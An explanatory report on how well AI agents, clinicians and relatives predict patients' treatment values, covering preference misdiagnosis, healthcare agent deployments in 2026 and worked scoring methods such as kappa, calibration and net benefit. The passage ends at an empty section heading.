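# How accurately AI agents can infer patients' treatment values from behavior

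## Treatment values and the agents that act on them

Treatment values are what matters to a patient in a treatment decision, such as length of life, comfort, independence or cost, and how much each matters. Anyone who arranges a patient's care relies on some belief about these values. For most of the history of medicine, clinicians and relatives arranged care. Now AI agents do too. These are AI systems that take actions for a user, such as booking or ordering, as well as giving answers.

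An agent can learn a patient's values through explicit elicitation, which means asking about them with ratings, rankings, trade-off questions or conversation. It can also use behavioral inference, estimating the values from what the patient does, such as past choices, missed refills, searches and messages. In most tests so far, AI has predicted patients' choices from their answers to structured questions, so the accuracy of behavioral inference is less settled than the published figures might suggest.

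### A decision that depends on the patient

A medical decision is preference-sensitive when it has more than one medically reasonable option and the best one depends on the patient's values. Some decisions depend little on values, such as whether to give antibiotics to an otherwise healthy adult with bacterial meningitis.

Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012) illustrate this with an imagined patient in the BMJ article *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*. Susan is 78 and has heart failure when she learns that she also has breast cancer. She dreads surgery but doesn't say so, and after some discussion of the options she accepts her doctor's advice to have it. The mastectomy goes as planned and the pathologist confirms the cancer. Afterwards Susan is anxious and low. Then she talks to a friend with breast cancer who turned surgery down and took hormone therapy to slow the disease, reasoning that something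 else would probably kill her before the cancer did her any harm. Susan now bitterly regrets the operation, which she would have refused if she had thought her options through.

The doctor diagnosed the disease correctly, and surgery was a reasonable treatment for it. But Susan's age and heart failure shortened the time in which a slowed cancer could hurt her, so she had less to gain from the operation than a younger, healthier woman would, and she still had to go through it. Another 78-year-old woman with the same two diagnoses might want the tumor out regardless, and the same advice would have been correct for her.

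Mulley and colleagues call what happened to Susan a preference misdiagnosis. A doctor makes a preference diagnosis by inferring what the patient would choose if she were fully informed. It is a misdiagnosis if the doctor is wrong about that choice or about what matters to the patient. Although Susan consented, her doctor's diagnosis was wrong, because it is judged against the choice she would have made had she known what her friend knew.

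They explain why they call the error silent by comparing Susan with a second imagined patient, Linda, who is 58 and healthy. Linda also has surgery for breast cancer, but the pathologist then finds no cancer in the tissue, because the hospital had mixed up the biopsy results. The hospital opens an inquiry at once, and Linda considers legal action. Susan's operation was just as unnecessary, but nobody investigates it, because no laboratory result contradicts her doctor and Susan, who sees no use in going back over it, tells no one. In *Patients' preferences matter*, the longer report behind the article, Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn observe that doctors rarely find out about such errors. They mainly recommended that Britain's National Health Service measure how often the errors happen and publish the result.

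An agent would have no advantage over the doctor. Its log of Susan's case would list a booked appointment, a signed consent form and a completed operation, each of which would look like a success.

### Values, preferences, and the evidence for each

A treatment preference is the option a patient favors in a particular decision. It depends on both the patient's values and the facts of the case as the patient understands them, so it can change while the values stay the same. Susan dreaded surgery as much after she spoke to her friend as before, but her treatment preference changed because she knew more about the alternatives. Patients with different values can also share a treatment preference. For example, one may choose surgery to live as long as possible and another to stop worrying about the tumor. Someone who knows only that both chose surgery cannot tell that their values differ, and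 may guess badly when the next decision involves a trade-off between length of life and peace of mind.

Patients often find values easier to report than preferences. Mulley and colleagues write that a patient may be unable to say which treatment she wants, but almost every patient can say which results she cares about. Their terms "priorities" and "outcome preferences" mean roughly what this report calls treatment values. Some priorities exist before any illness, such as an aversion to experimental treatments or an unusual concern with appearance. A record of these would be useful to a doctor or an agent, though a serious diagnosis is likely to change them. In chronic conditions such as diabetes or asthma, preferences also shift as patients try therapies and as their health changes.

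Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which observers infer from what people do. Explicit elicitation collects the first and behavioral inference uses the second. A discrete choice experiment is a survey in which participants choose repeatedly between described options so that researchers can estimate how much weight participants give each feature. Its results count as stated preferences because the choices are hypothetical.

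Either kind of evidence can mislead. A stated preference reflects what the patient knows at the time, along with any mistaken hopes or fears. A revealed preference has the same weakness and also depends on which options were offered and who gave the advice. Susan's case is especially awkward for behavioral inference because the only major treatment choice in her record is a mastectomy. An agent that took the record at face value would conclude that she favors surgery and carry her doctor's mistake into the next decision.

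### What agents do in health care in late 2026

Patients' own agents have made the most visible progress in booking appointments. Zocdoc, an American company that patients use to find clinicians and schedule visits, opened its platform to outside agents in October 2026. Hughes (2026) reported on October 28, in *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*, that an agent must register with Zocdoc and must have the patient's consent before it books or cancels. Pennic (2026) reported in *Zocdoc and Google Partner to Enable Agentic Booking Inside Gemini* that Google's Gemini app had gained Zocdoc booking in August.

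On December 3, Zocdoc announced a connection to Muse, Meta's personal agent. A user can describe a need, compare clinicians and open times in a network of more than 200,000 clinicians, and have Muse book the appointment. For some insurers, Muse can also look up how much the patient must still pay toward the deductible before coverage starts. Zocdoc says bookings by AI agents have doubled about every 12 days since early September (Pennic, 2026, *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta’s Muse*). Over three months, that rate would multiply bookings more than a hundredfold, but the starting number is not given and may have been small.

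Health systems are using their own agents to answer patients' calls to clinics and hospitals. On November 17, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, expanded one such service, Amazon Connect Health. Pennic (2026), in *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access*, lists four functions now in general release: managing appointments, handling prescription renewals and refill inquiries, resetting patient portal passwords, and answering requests for information. The agent schedules visits using the health system's own decision trees for the type of visit and the clinician. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, reported that Amazon states these agents give no clinical advice and transfer a call to staff if the caller has an urgent concern, becomes frustrated or asks for a person.

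Utah has gone further by letting an AI chatbot renew prescriptions. The company Doctronic has run the service since January 2026 under a state program that waives certain laws for companies testing new technology. The patient picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers some questions and pays $4. Doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system is meant to work alone and call a clinician only when its rules require one. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 refill requests made from January through September, according to company data cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). In March, eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The state's experiment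 has grown anyway, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists three more pilots, by Legion, Nolla and August AI.

Hospitals have to decide whether to allow patients' own AI agents. In *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026), Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, says the choice for hospitals is between blocking these agents and building their own. Epic, which makes electronic health record software, already has a patient-facing agent, Emmie, that helps with scheduling, and it plans to let outside agents connect to its software in 2027. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) quotes Epic executives as saying that the patient or the health system should decide which applications connect, but this doesn't settle what happens when the two disagree.

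AI agents are already common in health organizations. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials, conducted for the security company Imprivata, in which 28 percent of organizations had agents in production and another 44 percent were piloting or testing them. Evidence about how well agents perform has not kept up with their adoption. In a short review of clinical AI agents, Ardic (2026) found mostly technical validation studies, proofs of concept and conceptual frameworks, with little prospective testing in routine care.

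### Which actions carry a value judgment

Much of this work is clerical, meaning that every patient who asks for it wants the same result. For example, a caller locked out of the portal wants to get in. Other actions look clerical but involve a choice on which informed patients would differ. The table separates these two kinds of action within each task.

| Action | Clerical part | Part that depends on the patient's values |
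|---|---|---|
| Password reset, opening hours, parking | All of it | None |
| Deductible check | Looking up the balance | How much weight cost should have in what follows |
| Booking | Finding a time with a clinician the patient has named | Choosing the clinician |
| Refill | Confirming the prescription and sending it to the pharmacy | Whether the drug is still worth its side effects and price to this patient |
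| Referral | Completing forms and sending records | Whether to see a specialist, and which kind |
| Treatment recommendation | Listing the options | Choosing among them, whenever more than one is reasonable |

The choice of clinician is the easiest of these to underrate. It involves obvious trade-offs, such as a short wait against a short journey, or a low price against a doctor the patient already knows, but it can also determine the treatment. Mulley and colleagues warn that doctors tend to think the right treatment is the one they specialize in. They also report that in England in 2010, the rate at which patients with stable angina had a narrowed heart artery widened varied nearly tenfold among 152 local health authorities. They attribute such variation to uncertainty about what treatments do and what patients want, which leaves local resources to influence the decision. If an agent sends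 Susan to a surgeon on Thursday because the surgeon has a free slot, it has partly chosen surgery for her.

Financial incentives can also affect this choice. In *Will AI agents make your business more valuable or more vulnerable?*, Kharraz (2026), Zocdoc's chief executive, explains that clinicians pay the company a fee when it brings them new patients, and that eligible agent partners can earn revenue too. Kharraz calls these incentives aligned, and they do all favor a completed booking with a new clinician. But a patient who prefers to stay with her current doctor, or to wait and see whether the problem passes, brings in no such fee.

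A refill seems safer, because the patient has usually asked for it. The request is a kind of stated preference, though often a habitual one. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's licensing board, told the Associated Press that after six months a patient's medical history or situation has often changed, and that an earlier prescription does not show that the drug is appropriate now. Smith's concern is clinical, but values can change too. A blood pressure drug that causes dizziness lowers the risk of stroke but makes the patient less steady, and a patient who accepted that trade at 65 may reject it at 80. An agent may have little information about such a change. Nonalgorithmic reports that researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine found nothing in Doctronic's public materials to show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes, and the notes are where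 a doctor would have recorded what the patient cares about. The risk grows if an agent reorders on its own from a record of past purchases, because the patient has not requested the refill.

Agents are beginning to handle referrals as well. CVS Health, Cigna and two health AI companies, Abridge and Ambience, are using OpenAI agents, which operate ordinary software, for referrals and prior authorizations, the approvals an insurer requires before paying. Landi (2026), in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents*, describes the aim as relieving people of repetitive manual work. An agent that picks the specialist or treatment to request needs an estimate of the patient's values, but one that only files the paperwork for a decision already made does not.

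For any action in the right-hand column of the table, an agent's reading of the patient is a prediction that someone can check. In Susan's case, the agent would have had two diagnoses and perhaps some years of appointments and prescriptions to work from. A correct prediction would have been that she wanted above all to avoid an operation, or that she would choose hormone therapy once she understood it. An agent's accuracy over many patients is how often it correctly predicts, from what it has observed, what the informed patient would say matters or would choose.

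## Choosing the right answer and scoring a prediction against it

Checking a prediction requires a reference answer, which is a record of the patient's values or choice. Susan's file contains no good one because nobody asked her what she would choose once she understood hormone therapy. An evaluator would have to use other evidence, and the result would depend on which evidence they chose. For example, a prediction that Susan favored surgery would be correct when compared with the operation she had but wrong when compared with her later regret.

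### Five possible reference answers

The best reference answer for a treatment preference is the choice a patient states once she is informed, because that is the choice a preference misdiagnosis gets wrong. An evaluator has to check that she is informed, since patients in some trials chose differently after learning more about their options. *Measuring Decision Quality* (Sepucha and Fowler, 2013) describes a national survey of Americans who had made any of nine common medical decisions. How informed people felt did not correlate with how well they answered factual questions, so an evaluator has to test knowledge directly. Some informed patients will still be undecided. Sepucha and Fowler count them as a failure of the clinic, which should have helped them reach a preference. An evaluator of predictions should report these patients separately, because a predictor cannot be right or wrong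 about a choice they have not made.

Importance ratings suit predictions about values. The patient scores each goal from 0 (not at all important) to 10 (extremely important). A knee arthritis questionnaire, for example, lists relieving pain, avoiding surgery and avoiding a long recovery. Ratings don't force a trade-off, so a patient can give every goal a 10. Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues (2012), in a separate study also called *Measuring decision quality*, surveyed women after surgery for early breast cancer. Of these women, 88 percent gave a 10 to keeping the cancer from coming back in the breast. A predictor that guessed 10 for everyone would usually be right about that goal, but that wouldn't help anyone choose an operation. A fixed list may also leave out the goal that matters most to a patient.

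A held-out choice is one the patient has made that researchers hide from the predictor and use to test it. Most come from discrete choice experiments, so they are cheap to collect, and every participant sees the same description of the options. But people make these hypothetical choices inconsistently. *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents* repeated one survey question, which let participants pick either of two services or neither, and only 57.9 percent of the choices were the same the second time. A predictor that matched 58 percent of the second answers would have done as well as the participants' own first answers.

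The treatment a patient received is the easiest reference answer to find, because it is already in the record. But it also reflects the doctor's advice, the insurer's rules and what the hospital offers. In *Measuring decision quality*, Lee, Wetschler and colleagues (2014) surveyed survivors of early breast cancer, and only 43 percent said a doctor had asked whether they wanted chemotherapy. Sepucha and Fowler report that about 10 percent of breast cancer patients, and 25 percent of those with arthritis or a herniated disc, received treatment that did not match what they said they had wanted. If those figures are right, a perfect predictor of arthritis patients' preferences would score only 75 percent against their treatment records, and a predictor of doctors' habits might score higher.

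Regret can reveal a mistake, as it did in Susan's case, but it is an unreliable test of whether a choice fitted a patient's values. A patient can regret a choice that fitted her values because it turned out badly, and she never experiences the option she turned down. Regret is also uncommon. In the breast surgery study, 85 percent of the women whose operation did not match their goals would have chosen it again, so an evaluator who looked only for regret would have missed most of the mismatches. Among women whose operation did match, the figure was 91 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.

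### How decision quality instruments score a match

The breast cancer studies tested decision quality instruments, which are questionnaires that measure how much patients know about a particular medical decision and whether their treatments match their goals. The surgery instrument covers the choice between mastectomy, which removes the whole breast, and lumpectomy, which removes the tumor and usually requires radiation afterwards. Women live equally long after either operation, but the two differ in appearance, in the need for radiation and in the chance that cancer returns in the same breast.

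The knowledge score is the percentage of factual questions that a patient answers correctly, and "I am not sure" counts as wrong. The 440 women in the study averaged 53 percent, while doctors and nurses averaged 88 percent. Healthy volunteers who had never faced the decision averaged 49 percent, not significantly below the patients. Only 57 percent of the patients knew that survival was the same after both operations. The women answered about two and a half years after the decision and may have forgotten much of what they had learned. Sepucha and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 98 percent of newly diagnosed women answered the survival question correctly just after using a patient decision aid, a tool that explains the options and helps patients work out what matters to them. An evaluator who wants informed choices should therefore collect them soon after patients have learned about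 the options.

The concordance score measures the match between a woman's goals and her treatment. Researchers collect each woman's ratings of her goals and fit a logistic regression, a formula that turns the ratings into a probability of having had a mastectomy. Each extra point for "remove breast for peace of mind" multiplied the odds of mastectomy by 1.88, each point for avoiding radiation by 1.23, and each point for keeping the breast by 0.79. A woman's treatment counts as concordant if her probability was at least 0.5 and she had a mastectomy, or if it was below 0.5 and she had a lumpectomy.

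By this measure, 89 percent of the women had treatment that matched their goals. Since 272 of the 383 women in the analysis had a lumpectomy, guessing "lumpectomy" every time would have been right for 71 percent, so the formula added 18 percentage points. That gain may be overstated, because the researchers scored the formula on the same women they had used to build it, and the women rated their goals long after surgery, when some may have come to value whatever they had chosen. The method also treats the usual pattern of care as correct. If surgeons had pushed every woman with a certain fear toward mastectomy, those mastectomies would have counted as matches.

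The chemotherapy instrument shows that a concordance score can be high even when it reflects little about patients' values. Lee and colleagues applied the same method to 232 women with stage I breast cancer, for most of whom guidelines leave the choice of chemotherapy open. The formula included the women's goals, their age and whether the tumor had hormone receptors. It matched the treatment of 180 women (77.6 percent), including 137 of the 148 who had no chemotherapy but only 43 of the 84 who had it. None of the goals had a meaningful association with having chemotherapy, so the predictions depended almost entirely on age and receptor status. Lee and colleagues suggest that doctors may have decided on clinical grounds with little regard for goals, or that the questionnaire may have missed the goals that mattered. Either way, an AI model trained on medical records could reach a similar score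 by learning what doctors usually do for a woman of a given age with a given tumor.

Sepucha and Fowler compare this method with two simpler ones. A dissonance score averages the patient's ratings of the goals that count against the treatment she received, so a woman who had a mastectomy and rated keeping her breast a 9 would score high. The score weights those goals equally and the regression uses the average patient's weights for everyone, so neither lets a patient set her own. A simple match compares the treatment the patient says she wanted with the one she got. Sepucha and Fowler prefer the match for measuring clinics' performance until researchers agree on something better, though critics call it a low standard. The same comparison is a good way to test an AI agent, with the agent's prediction in place of the treatment received, provided the patients also pass a knowledge test.

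### Agreement and chance: a worked example

The simplest score is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the prediction matches the reference answer. Van der Velden, van Laarhoven and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis*, published enough detail to show what this rate can leave out. They asked patients at seven Dutch hospitals whether they wanted to know how likely they were to die of their cancer within a year, and asked each patient's physician to guess the patient's answer. This is a preference about information, not treatment, but the scoring works the same way. Both answers were available for 518 patients.

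| Physician's guess | Patient did not want to know | Patient wanted to know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not want to know | 81 | 153 | 234 |
| Wants to know | 80 | 204 | 284 |
| Total | 161 | 357 | 518 |

The physicians were right for 285 of the 518 patients (81 + 204), an agreement rate of 55 percent. That is slightly better than a coin toss but worse than guessing "wants to know" every time, which would have been right for 69 percent, because 357 patients wanted to know. Any agreement rate should be reported with this baseline. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that the more unevenly the answers are distributed, the more easily a constant guess can have higher accuracy than a real model.

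Kappa corrects agreement for what chance alone would produce. To find chance agreement, suppose the physicians had made the same number of guesses of each kind but handed them out at random. They would have been right about "does not want to know" in a share of cases equal to (234 / 518) × (161 / 518), or 0.140. For "wants to know" the share is (284 / 518) × (357 / 518), or 0.378. Together these make 0.518. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

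kappa = (0.550 − 0.518) / (1 − 0.518) = 0.066

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the physicians' guesses contained almost no information about their own patients. The constant guess has a kappa of exactly 0, because chance alone would produce its 69 percent agreement.

Accuracy within each preference group shows which patients are misjudged. The physicians were right for 50 percent of the patients who did not want to know the figure and 57 percent of those who did. The average of the two, called balanced accuracy, is 54 percent, and any constant guess scores 50. Guessing that every patient wanted to know would have been wrong for all 161 who did not. The table's rows show how often each prediction was right, which matters because an agent has only the prediction to go on when it acts. When a physician guessed that a patient did not want to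 know, the guess was right 35 percent of the time (81 of 234). Among all the patients, 31 percent did not want to know, so the physician's guess added little information.

Van der Velden and colleagues advise some caution about these results. Some patients saw several physicians and may have had little contact with the one who predicted their preference. Physicians could not answer "I don't know", so some of their answers may have been guesses. The yes-or-no question also did not capture mixed feelings. Patients who preferred not to know agreed more strongly, on average, with reasons for wanting complete information about their illness than with reasons for wanting less.

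Kappa can mislead as well. Suppose 90 of 100 patients want a treatment, and a predictor correctly identifies the preferences of 85 of them and 5 of the other 10. Agreement is 90 percent, but kappa is only 0.44 because chance agreement is already 82 percent. If the patients were evenly split, the same agreement would give a kappa of 0.8. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that this paradox becomes evident once more than about 60 percent of cases have the same answer. Two kappas are therefore hard to compare unless the studies had a similar mix of patients, and a report of a predictor's accuracy should include the full table of counts.

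### Errors about groups and errors about one person

The physicians overestimated how many patients would rather not know, guessing 45 percent when the true figure was 31 percent. They also misjudged individual patients, since most of those they picked out as not wanting to know did want to know.

Correcting the error about the group would have helped very little. If the physicians had known the true proportion and assigned their guesses at random to match it, they would have been right about 57 percent of the time (0.31² + 0.69²). If they had instead kept the wrong total of 234 but included all 161 of the right patients, they would have been right for 445 of the 518, or 86 percent, and kappa would have been 0.71.

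| Way of guessing | Agreement | Right among those who did not want to know | Right among those who did | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 55% | 50% | 57% | 0.066 |
| Always "wants to know" | 69% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Random, in the true proportions | 57% | 31% | 69% | 0 |
| Wrong total, right patients included | 86% | 100% | 80% | 0.71 |

Knowing more about groups does not necessarily solve the problem. In the Dutch study, 37 percent of women preferred not to know, compared with 25 percent of men. The figure rose from 22 percent among patients receiving no drug treatment for their cancer to 44 percent among those on their third or later course. But most patients in every reported subgroup wanted to know, so a predictor that used any one of these traits to find the most likely answer would still guess "wants to know" for everybody. An AI model can therefore agree with patients more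 often than clinicians do by learning what patients in general want. An evaluator who wants to know how well the model predicts an individual's preferences should check how much it improves on a guess based on age, sex and diagnosis alone.

### Scoring probabilities

Many AI models produce a probability, such as an 80 percent chance that a patient would choose surgery, which an agent could use to decide when to act and when to ask. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 80 of every 100 patients given an 80 percent chance choose surgery. Discrimination is a separate property, the ability to give higher probabilities to patients who will choose surgery than to those who won't. A model that gave every Dutch patient a 69 percent chance of wanting to know would be calibrated for the group but would not discriminate at all.

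The reverse also happens. Van Calster and colleagues examine a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is cancerous, using data from 894 women. In pairs of one woman with cancer and one without, the model gave the woman with cancer the higher probability 91 percent of the time. But there were 23 percent more cancers than its probabilities implied. Correcting the probabilities reduced accuracy at the usual cutoff of 10 percent. The corrected model caught more cancers but raised more false alarms, and accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal errors.

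Patients rarely think two errors are equally bad. Booking an operation that a patient doesn't want may be far worse than failing to book one she does want, since she can still ask for it. Van Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit, which weights errors by their harm and subtracts them from the successes. Suppose an agent books surgery for 60 patients, 54 of whom want it, and one unwanted booking does as much harm as nine wanted bookings do good. The net benefit is 54 − (9 × 6) = 0. The agent is right in 90 percent of its bookings, but its patients as a group are no better off than if it had booked nothing. With those weights, it should book without asking only when the calibrated probability that a patient wants surgery is above 90 percent.

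### The limit set by unstable answers

No predictor can match a patient's answers perfectly if the patient gives different answers to the same question. Researchers measure this by asking the question twice. For ratings, they usually report an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between patients. It is 1 if every patient gives the same rating both times. When patients completed the breast surgery instrument twice, about four weeks apart, the correlation was between 0.64 and 0.87 for five goals and 0.61 for a sixth, avoiding the hassle of radiation. For the goals in the chemotherapy instrument, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. The target in both studies was 0.7. These women had made their decisions years earlier, so new medical facts probably explain little of the change in their answers.

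In standard measurement theory, a prediction's correlation with a single rating can be no higher than the square root of the rating's reliability. This limit is about 0.75 for the least stable chemotherapy goal and about 0.93 for the most stable surgery goal.

A similar limit applies to yes-or-no answers. Suppose each patient has a settled answer and reports it correctly with probability q, with independent errors on different occasions. Two reports agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². If patients repeat their answers 85 percent of the time, q is about 0.92, so even an agent that always predicted the settled answer would match a single report only about 92 percent of the time.

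Repeat rates near 85 percent are realistic. In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, 82.7 percent of participants gave the same answer both times they were asked whether they would rather be dead or live in the worst health state on a questionnaire. Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues (2019), in *The stability of treatment preferences among patients with advanced cancer*, asked 104 Americans with a life expectancy of six months or less to choose between care that extended life and care that relieved discomfort. A month later, 81 percent gave the same answer. During follow-up of up to three months, 32 percent changed their answer at least once, and one patient switched at every interview.

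Reviews of this research seem to disagree about how stable such preferences are. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found that more than 70 percent of preferences were stable in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of those studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences.

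Part of the disagreement comes from how changes were counted. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change, and a patient who answers seven times has more chances to change than one who answers twice. Among the 15 better studies, each additional interview was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed, while the length of follow-up made no clear difference. This pattern fits fluctuating answers better than steadily drifting values, although 15 studies are too few to be sure. Some changes had identifiable causes, including a hospital stay, distress, or a mistaken view of the prognosis.

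Patients' values are not reliably more stable than their preferences. Murali and colleagues found no difference in stability between broad goals and specific treatment choices. But some goals are more stable than others. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, a study of frail older people over 24 weeks, 61 percent gave a consistent rating to extending life, while at least 80 percent did so for each of five other goals, such as comfort and independence. An agent might therefore rely on a record of a patient's wish for comfort for longer than on a record of how much she wants to extend her life.

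The calculation of the limit treats differences between answers as slips. If a patient has changed her mind, an agent with current information could do better than the limit, and one with old information could do worse. If she has a lasting misconception, she may give the same uninformed answer every time, and the high repeat rate will conceal the problem. Asking some patients again after a few days and testing their knowledge would help distinguish these cases.

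An evaluator can then judge a score by where it falls between the baseline and the limit. In Jabbarian and colleagues' study, 53 percent of patients first chose to extend life, so guessing that answer for everyone would have scored 53 percent, the baseline. If all the changes over the first month were slips, a predictor that knew every patient's real preference would have scored about 89 percent, the limit. A predictor that was right for 80 percent of these patients would have been three-quarters of the way from the baseline to the limit.

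## How often clinicians and relatives misread patients

Clinicians and relatives already predict patients' treatment values, so their accuracy is the obvious standard for judging an agent. Published estimates of that accuracy vary widely. HIV specialists in one survey described their patients' priorities almost perfectly, while cancer doctors in another study agreed with only one of the ten patients who wanted no chemotherapy. Much of this variation arises because the researchers asked different questions.

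### Prediction, advice and personal preference

Some researchers ask clinicians to predict what a patient wants, while others ask which treatment the clinicians recommend or would choose for themselves. Only a wrong prediction is a misreading, because a clinician can understand what a patient wants and still disagree. Susan's surgeon could have known that she dreaded an operation and still advised one because he thought it would help her live longer. An oncologist who would refuse chemotherapy for himself may know that his patient wants it.

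Predictions can also be about one patient, as in van der Velden and colleagues' study, or about patients in general. A physician who describes the typical patient well may still be wrong about many individuals.

### The breast cancer figures

The most quoted figures come from breast cancer. Mulley and colleagues write that doctors believe 71 percent of patients rate keeping their breast as a top priority, but only 7 percent do. For patients considering chemotherapy, they write, doctors believe 96 percent rate living as long as possible as a top priority, but 59 percent do. They credit both comparisons to a 2010 study by Lee and colleagues, published four years before the chemotherapy survey described above.

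Lee and colleagues surveyed patients and providers to choose which facts and goals to include in decision quality instruments, not to measure how well doctors know their patients. They ran three surveys, one each on surgery, breast reconstruction, and chemotherapy or hormone therapy. An average of 17 patients and 21 providers answered each survey, so the 7 percent is probably one woman.

The gap between patients and providers over keeping the breast is still too wide to be chance. The published percentages would match counts of 1 in 15 patients and 15 in 21 providers. With those counts, the true figure could plausibly be as high as 32 percent for patients and as low as 48 percent for providers, so the ranges would not overlap.

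A bigger problem is that "Doctors believe that 71 percent of patients" sounds as if each doctor had estimated a percentage. The survey collected providers' views on the importance of each goal, so 71 percent is more likely the share of providers who thought that keeping the breast was a top priority for patients. If so, only the gap on keeping the breast is clearly a mistake. Just 7 percent of patients put that goal at the top, so a provider who correctly described the typical patient would have left it out. Living as long as possible was a top goal for 59 percent of patients, so every provider who understood the typical patient would have named it, and the actual 96 percent would be close to ideal.

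Both comparisons are between groups: Lee and colleagues did not pair doctors with their own patients, so the figures can't show how often doctors misread the patients they treat. The figures are also a weak basis for guessing an individual patient's priorities. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* proposes collecting data on patients' priorities, and gives the 7 percent as an example, so that doctors can form a provisional view before a conversation. But it warns them never to assume that a patient is average. The 7 percent may also depend on a single woman's answer, which would make it unreliable even as a description of the average patient.

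### Predictions about seriously ill patients

SUPPORT, a large American study of seriously ill hospital patients, compared physicians' beliefs with their own patients' preferences. *Factors that predict outcome of intensive care treatment in very elderly patients* (de Rooij, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2005) summarizes its results for 4,556 patients. Physicians were right about the patient's preference in 45 percent of cases, were wrong in 30 percent, and did not know in the other 25 percent.

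Their accuracy is therefore 45 percent if "I don't know" counts as a failure, and 60 percent if only the 75 percent of cases they answered are counted. Evaluators should publish both figures for any agent that can report uncertainty. A doctor or agent that admits to not knowing can then ask the patient, whereas one that is confidently wrong has no reason to.

The physicians wrongly believed that patients did not want life-extending care 79 percent of the time when the patient was over 80, compared with 36 percent when the patient was under 50. These are presumably percentages of the patients who did want such care. Older patients do refuse some treatments more often, which makes age a tempting guide. In another study that de Rooij and colleagues describe, 22 percent of patients aged 65 and over wanted resuscitation once they knew the chance of surviving it, compared with 6 percent of those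 aged 86 and over. But a physician or an AI model that relies on age will tend to misjudge the old people who still want treatment.

That study also shows that an accurate prediction can look wrong when it is compared with a choice the patient made without key information. Before the patients learned the odds of survival, 41 percent wanted resuscitation. If the researchers had asked only then, a physician who correctly predicted every patient's informed choice would have appeared wrong about roughly a fifth of them.

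Physicians in Taiwan made the opposite error, expecting patients to want more treatment than they did. *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 177 physicians in community medical teams and 314 patients registered with those teams for continuing care. Nearly 90 percent of the patients said they would favor supportive care over life-prolonging treatment at the end of life. Only 15.8 percent of the physicians thought their patients felt this way. About a third thought patients favored prolonging life, and almost half thought they had no preference.

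The design probably exaggerates the gap. The patients were 41 years old on average and were imagining a terminal illness. About 60 percent of the physicians had cared for terminal patients and may have been thinking of them instead. Each physician also gave a single answer for all patients, so those whose patients had different preferences might reasonably have chosen "no preference". The same physicians did much better on a question about information. When asked about terminal illness, 98 percent of patients wanted to be told if they had one, and 85 percent of physicians thought patients would want this. Physicians may therefore know whether patients want to be told without knowing which treatment they want.

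### HIV specialists who predicted well

Mühlbacher, Stoll and colleagues (2013) ran a discrete choice experiment in Germany with 218 HIV patients. They then showed the same eight pairs of imaginary treatments to 131 physicians and asked which treatment in each pair their patients would choose. Their paper, *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy*, reports the weight that each group's choices implied for six treatment features. The table rescales the weights so that the largest in each group is 10.

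| Feature | Patients | Physicians predicting for patients |
|---|---|---|
| Disease not obvious to other people | 10 | 10 |
| Less frequent diarrhea and nausea | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Able to take part in social life | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Largest gain in life expectancy | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| No more than three tablets a day | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Long-term side effects unlikely | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The physicians correctly predicted that hiding the disease mattered most to patients by a wide margin, and far more than living as long as possible. Experience may explain their accuracy, since 85 percent of them had treated at least 50 HIV patients in the previous year. Mühlbacher and colleagues add that German HIV patients tend to be well informed and to stay with the same doctor for a long time.

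The eight pairs in the choice experiment also left out the three features that physicians misjudged most. Both groups had rated the importance of 26 features from 0 to 100, and most of the physicians' average ratings were within 10 points of the patients'. But patients gave 90 to a drug that does not cause resistance, and physicians guessed 60. Keeping later treatments available scored 88 among patients and 62 among physicians, and being able to take the drug alongside treatment for other illnesses scored 80 and 56. A test could overstate an agent's accuracy in the same way if its designers selected only a few features.

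The comparison has other weaknesses. The patients and physicians came from separate sources, so the patients may have differed from those the physicians treated. Janssen-Cilag, a drug company, funded the study, employed one of its authors and supplied the physicians' addresses from its marketing database. Because the experiment compared averages, it can't show whether any physician would have predicted a particular patient's choice.

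### What oncologists advised and what patients preferred

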